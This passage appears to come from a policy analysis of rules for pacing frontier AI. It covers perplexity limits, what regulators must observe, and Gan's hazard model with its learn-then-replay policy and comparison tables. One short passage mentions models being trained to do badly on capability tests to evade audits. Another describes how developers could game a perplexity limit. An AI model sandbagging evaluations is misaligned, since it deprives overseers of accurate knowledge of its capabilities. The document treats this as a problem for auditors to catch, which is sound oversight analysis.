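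Such a limit needs a measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text. A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

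Perplexity has advantages over the alternatives. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks it is a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent speed-up seems to come from more efficient use of it.

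The main objection is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica reports capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic said that labs would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the extra time to find better ways to train models.

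In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that developers could game a perplexity limit, for example by training a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would look safe. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though weaker than other pacing rules.

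Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behaved the same way, a strict limit would make a year's progress take about 23 months, or anywhere from 16 to 34. Labs might put more effort into reinforcement learning once the limit applied, so the delay could be shorter.

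### What a regulator would have to see

The proposals differ as much in what a regulator must observe as in how far they slow AI:

| Rule | What the regulator must observe | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on capabilities | Whether any computing power trains or improves models | Internal models keep getting better |
| Minimum shares | How companies use their computing power, and what their safety teams publish | Capability rises as fast as before, or the published work does little for safety |
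| Older models for research | Which model does each piece of research | Logs show newer models at work |
| Cap on monthly risk | The risk itself, through assessors' estimates | Assessors sharply raise their estimates after an incident, or nothing shows until a catastrophe |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Training and safety practices inside each company | Outsiders discover incidents that the evaluators missed |
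| Perplexity limit | Every lab's score on the same text | Capability rises while perplexity stays level |

Most of these rules need a separate check on capability. The AI Futures Project suggests testing internal models with a combined measure, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, that includes some private tests. It expects that some companies might train models to do badly on them, and that auditors could catch this by retraining the models on the tested skills.

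### Can a limit on danger fit inside the lead?

A government that sets the pace of AI wants to keep the danger low and the delay short, but it may not be able to do both. Gan works out when it can, which depends on how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. Nobody has measured that.

In the model, a lab divides its growing computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The hazard at any moment is

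(*h* + *k* × speed) × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>.

Here *h* is the monthly hazard from having the current model in the world, *k* is the hazard from each step of progress towards a stronger one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

Gan's example follows the AI Futures Project's judgments. It starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI is better than top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rival would need a year to catch up, so every stage of progress may arrive up to 12 months late. The ceiling on hazard is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The calculation has five steps:

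1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means an average wait of about 11 days before a catastrophe. That is 57 times the ceiling.
2. Cutting the hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the lab would need about 17 months.
4. The lab has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of delay.
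5. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the example assumes, no rule can keep both promises.

The test is lenient because it counts all 30 months as time for safety work, even though the lab must also build the final model in that time. Passing it therefore doesn't guarantee success.

### Learn, then replay

Gan also finds a policy that does work if safety research is productive enough. For the first year, the lab stops building stronger models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops the models it would have built anyway, in the same order and at the same speed, but one year later.

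The replay needs only a small share of the lab's computing power because that power quadruples during the year. Research that would have taken half of it before the increase takes an eighth afterward, and the rest can go to safety. The policy meets both commitments if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither provide a successful policy nor show that none exists.

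At a research productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main example. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, mostly at the beginning, because they get nothing until month 30. If research is as productive as the example assumes, the risk falls to 2%. In that case, the lab can also choose a milder version, in which it learns for 7.5 months and then gives customers 39% of its computing power. Customers then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk is 8%.

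The five-year figure makes the policy look easier than it would be. A company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for computing power that quadruples every year, but Gan's model assumes that this growth continues regardless of what the company earns.

The inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The 75% risk comes from the AI Futures Project, while Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for such outcomes. Starting from a lower risk doesn't change the 0.57 or the 0.69 if the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion. At 10%, the matching ceiling would be 0.0037 a month. The estimate of safety research's productivity comes from the Project's guess that a well-run safety regime could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan converts this into a rate, with a month of ordinary safety research removing 8.3% of all later hazard.

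This model represents the rival only as a fixed deadline, so the rival doesn't speed up when it sees an opportunity or slow down when the leader does. The AI Futures Project expects that China would slow down if the leader did, because its labs would have less to copy.

### What a year of delay buys under each rule

A month of delay can improve safety by very different amounts, depending on how labs use it. In Gan's example, a lab that puts everything into safety research learns 2.7 times as fast as usual, while one that puts everything into serving customers learns half as fast. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay about the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, similarly argues that the amount of useful safety work matters more than the length of a slowdown.

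Gan compared the rules by giving each one a year of delay. The exception was a minimum safety share, which takes computing power only from customers and so delays nothing. The range in the last column covers ten versions of the model, with different assumptions about safety research and about danger after the final model arrives. Full speed carries a 75% risk in all ten.

| Rule | Fall in risk, main example | Range |
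|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 59 points | 15 to 71 |
| Pause, with research computing moved to safety | 55 points | 21 to 68 |
| Minimum safety share, no delay | 29 points | 7 to 44 |
| Pause, with all computing serving customers | 12 points | 6 to 17 |
| Monthly ceiling on hazard | 11 points | A rise of 24 to a fall of 74 |
| Older models for research | 7 points | A rise of 12 to a fall of 36 |

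The simple pause that the AI Futures Project would start with does poorly because it also stops most safety research. Moving the freed computing power to safety research would make the pause more than four times as effective, but a regulator would then have to check that the work was safety research.

The monthly ceiling does badly here because the simulated lab slows down only enough to stay within it and can spend many months near the limit. Thirty months at the full ceiling would add up to a 77% risk. Learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling with a much lower total risk because its hazard is near the limit only at the end. A regulator that chose a monthly ceiling would therefore also need to limit total risk.

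A ceiling also makes the delay unpredictable. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the simulated lab needs 25 months of delay instead of 12, and if it is a quarter as productive, the lab needs 52. Minimum shares fix the dates in advance and let the risk vary, so they better suit a country that worries about a close rival and doesn't know how productive its safety research will be.

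### Whether to spend the delay early or late

The best time for a pause depends on whether the danger comes from the AI models themselves or from the steps from one model to the next. Moving more slowly through the same models doesn't change the total hazard from the steps, but it increases the total hazard from the models, because each one is around for longer. During a pause, the steps stop but the current model remains dangerous, as in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis. Gan takes the distinction between the two sources of danger from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the account of how slowing down affects each from *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2026 working paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

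Slowing down can therefore increase the risk if nobody learns anything. In Gan's example, if safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and a lag on research models would raise it by 17.

If researchers do learn, a month's pause changes the total hazard by the amount it saves later minus the amount it adds now. The value of the month is

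*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the hazard still ahead and *w* is the hazard of waiting with the current model. At the start, with safety research at its usual level, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value falls as the lab builds more dangerous models and leaves less hazard ahead, and it reaches zero in month 15.9 of the original 18. By then waiting is itself too dangerous.

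The AI Futures Project prefers to save most of the delay for later, when going too fast is riskier and AI systems can help with alignment. According to Gan, Bostrom also allows in his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a later pause could be worth more if stronger models make safety research more productive. Amodei reasons the same way about 2023, since he thinks researchers had to wait for models worth studying.

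In Gan's example, higher productivity justifies waiting only if early lessons also lose much of their value as models change. Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time for a year-long pause is still the start. If productivity triples and only half of the early knowledge carries over, the best time moves to month 9.2, and the pause leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% if it starts immediately.

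So even in the case most favourable to waiting, it gains only 3 points, and it is easy to wait too long. If the ceiling in that case were 0.15 a month, about three times the original, a year-long pause would keep both promises only if it started between months 13.5 and 15.8. A regulator would have about ten weeks to recognise the right moment, just as progress was nearing its fastest. In the example, the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

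An early pause carries its own risk, because capability can jump afterwards if computing power builds up unused. Gan finds that a year's pause at the start could still slightly reduce the overall risk, even if nobody learned anything, because the lab would then pass through the most dangerous stages faster. But this assumes that taking a step quickly doesn't make it more dangerous. If fast progress leaves too little time to notice problems, the pause could increase the risk instead. The lab can avoid the jump by replaying development at its original speed after the pause.

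Nobody knows exactly when the 18 months would begin. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now, but all support trying a moderate form immediately. That would give regulators practice and help show how productive safety research is before they had to rely on it.

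### How the preferred pace changes

Gan's formulas also show what happens when one input changes at a time. The table gives the chance of catastrophe if a lab spends the whole delay on safety research and then replays development, with all spare computing power going to safety. The last two columns also assume, as Gan does not, that each month of delay shifts 1% or 3% of the original hazard to developers outside the rule, who work at full speed and learn nothing from the safety research. Those percentages are invented for illustration.

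| Delay | Main example | Safety research half as productive | 1% displaced per month | 3% displaced per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 73% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 months | 17% | 61% | 19% | 22% |
| 4 months | 10% | 50% | 14% | 23% |
| 6 months | 6% | 41% | 13% | 26% |
| 8 months | 4% | 33% | 14% | 30% |
| 12 months | 2% | 22% | 17% | 40% |

**A shorter lead** rules out the longer delays. In the main example, the lab needs about 4.5 months of delay to stay under the original ceiling, so a four-month lead isn't quite enough. A six-month lead is enough only if safety research is at least 0.91 times as productive as assumed. But a country with little time can still do more safety research. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25%, taking the whole increase from customers, cuts the risk from 75% to 46% without any delay.

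The length of the lead can also change during a slowdown. The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them. A government that planned to do this would need to frequently measure both countries' models, including unreleased ones.

A longer delay is more valuable if safety research is less productive, up to a point. Extending the delay from 6 months to 12 reduces the risk by 4 points in the main example, and by 19 points if research is half as productive as assumed. The delay needed to keep the risk under the ceiling also grows, from 4.5 months to 8.6 if research is 80% as productive, and to 22.5 if it is half as productive. In that last case, a country with a year's lead would have to accept more risk or persuade its rival to slow down too. If research is hardly productive, waiting stops helping, and it is better to find a different kind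 of safety work.

This gives regulators a reason to review the pace as results arrive, as under the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Disappointing results from the first few months could justify a longer slowdown, and repeated failure would be a reason to stop relying on the research.

The more development a delay displaces, the shorter the best delay. If no development moves elsewhere, the longest delay in the table is the safest. If 1% of the original hazard moves each month, the risk is lowest with a delay of about six months, and if 3% moves, about three months. After that, each extra month adds more risk elsewhere than it removes from the lab's own models.

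Some development may be outside the rule from the start. If a tenth of the original hazard came from developers the rule didn't cover, a full year's delay would leave a risk of about 15% instead of 2%. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* lists secret projects as one of two major risks of an agreed slowdown, but describes the collapse of the agreement as the bigger one.

The publication rule in the AI Futures Project's second option could reduce this danger, because developers outside the rule could use the safety research that companies publish. The danger may therefore be smaller than the displacement columns show. But a developer that moved to avoid safety rules may choose not to apply that research.

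How a rule treats customers may also affect how much development moves outside it. The strictest form of learn-then-replay gives customers nothing for 30 months, so they would take their money to any developer still willing to serve them. If nobody moves, the risk is 2% under the strict version and 8% under the milder one. But if the strict version pushed even 4% of the original hazard outside the rule and the milder one pushed none, the two would be about equally dangerous.
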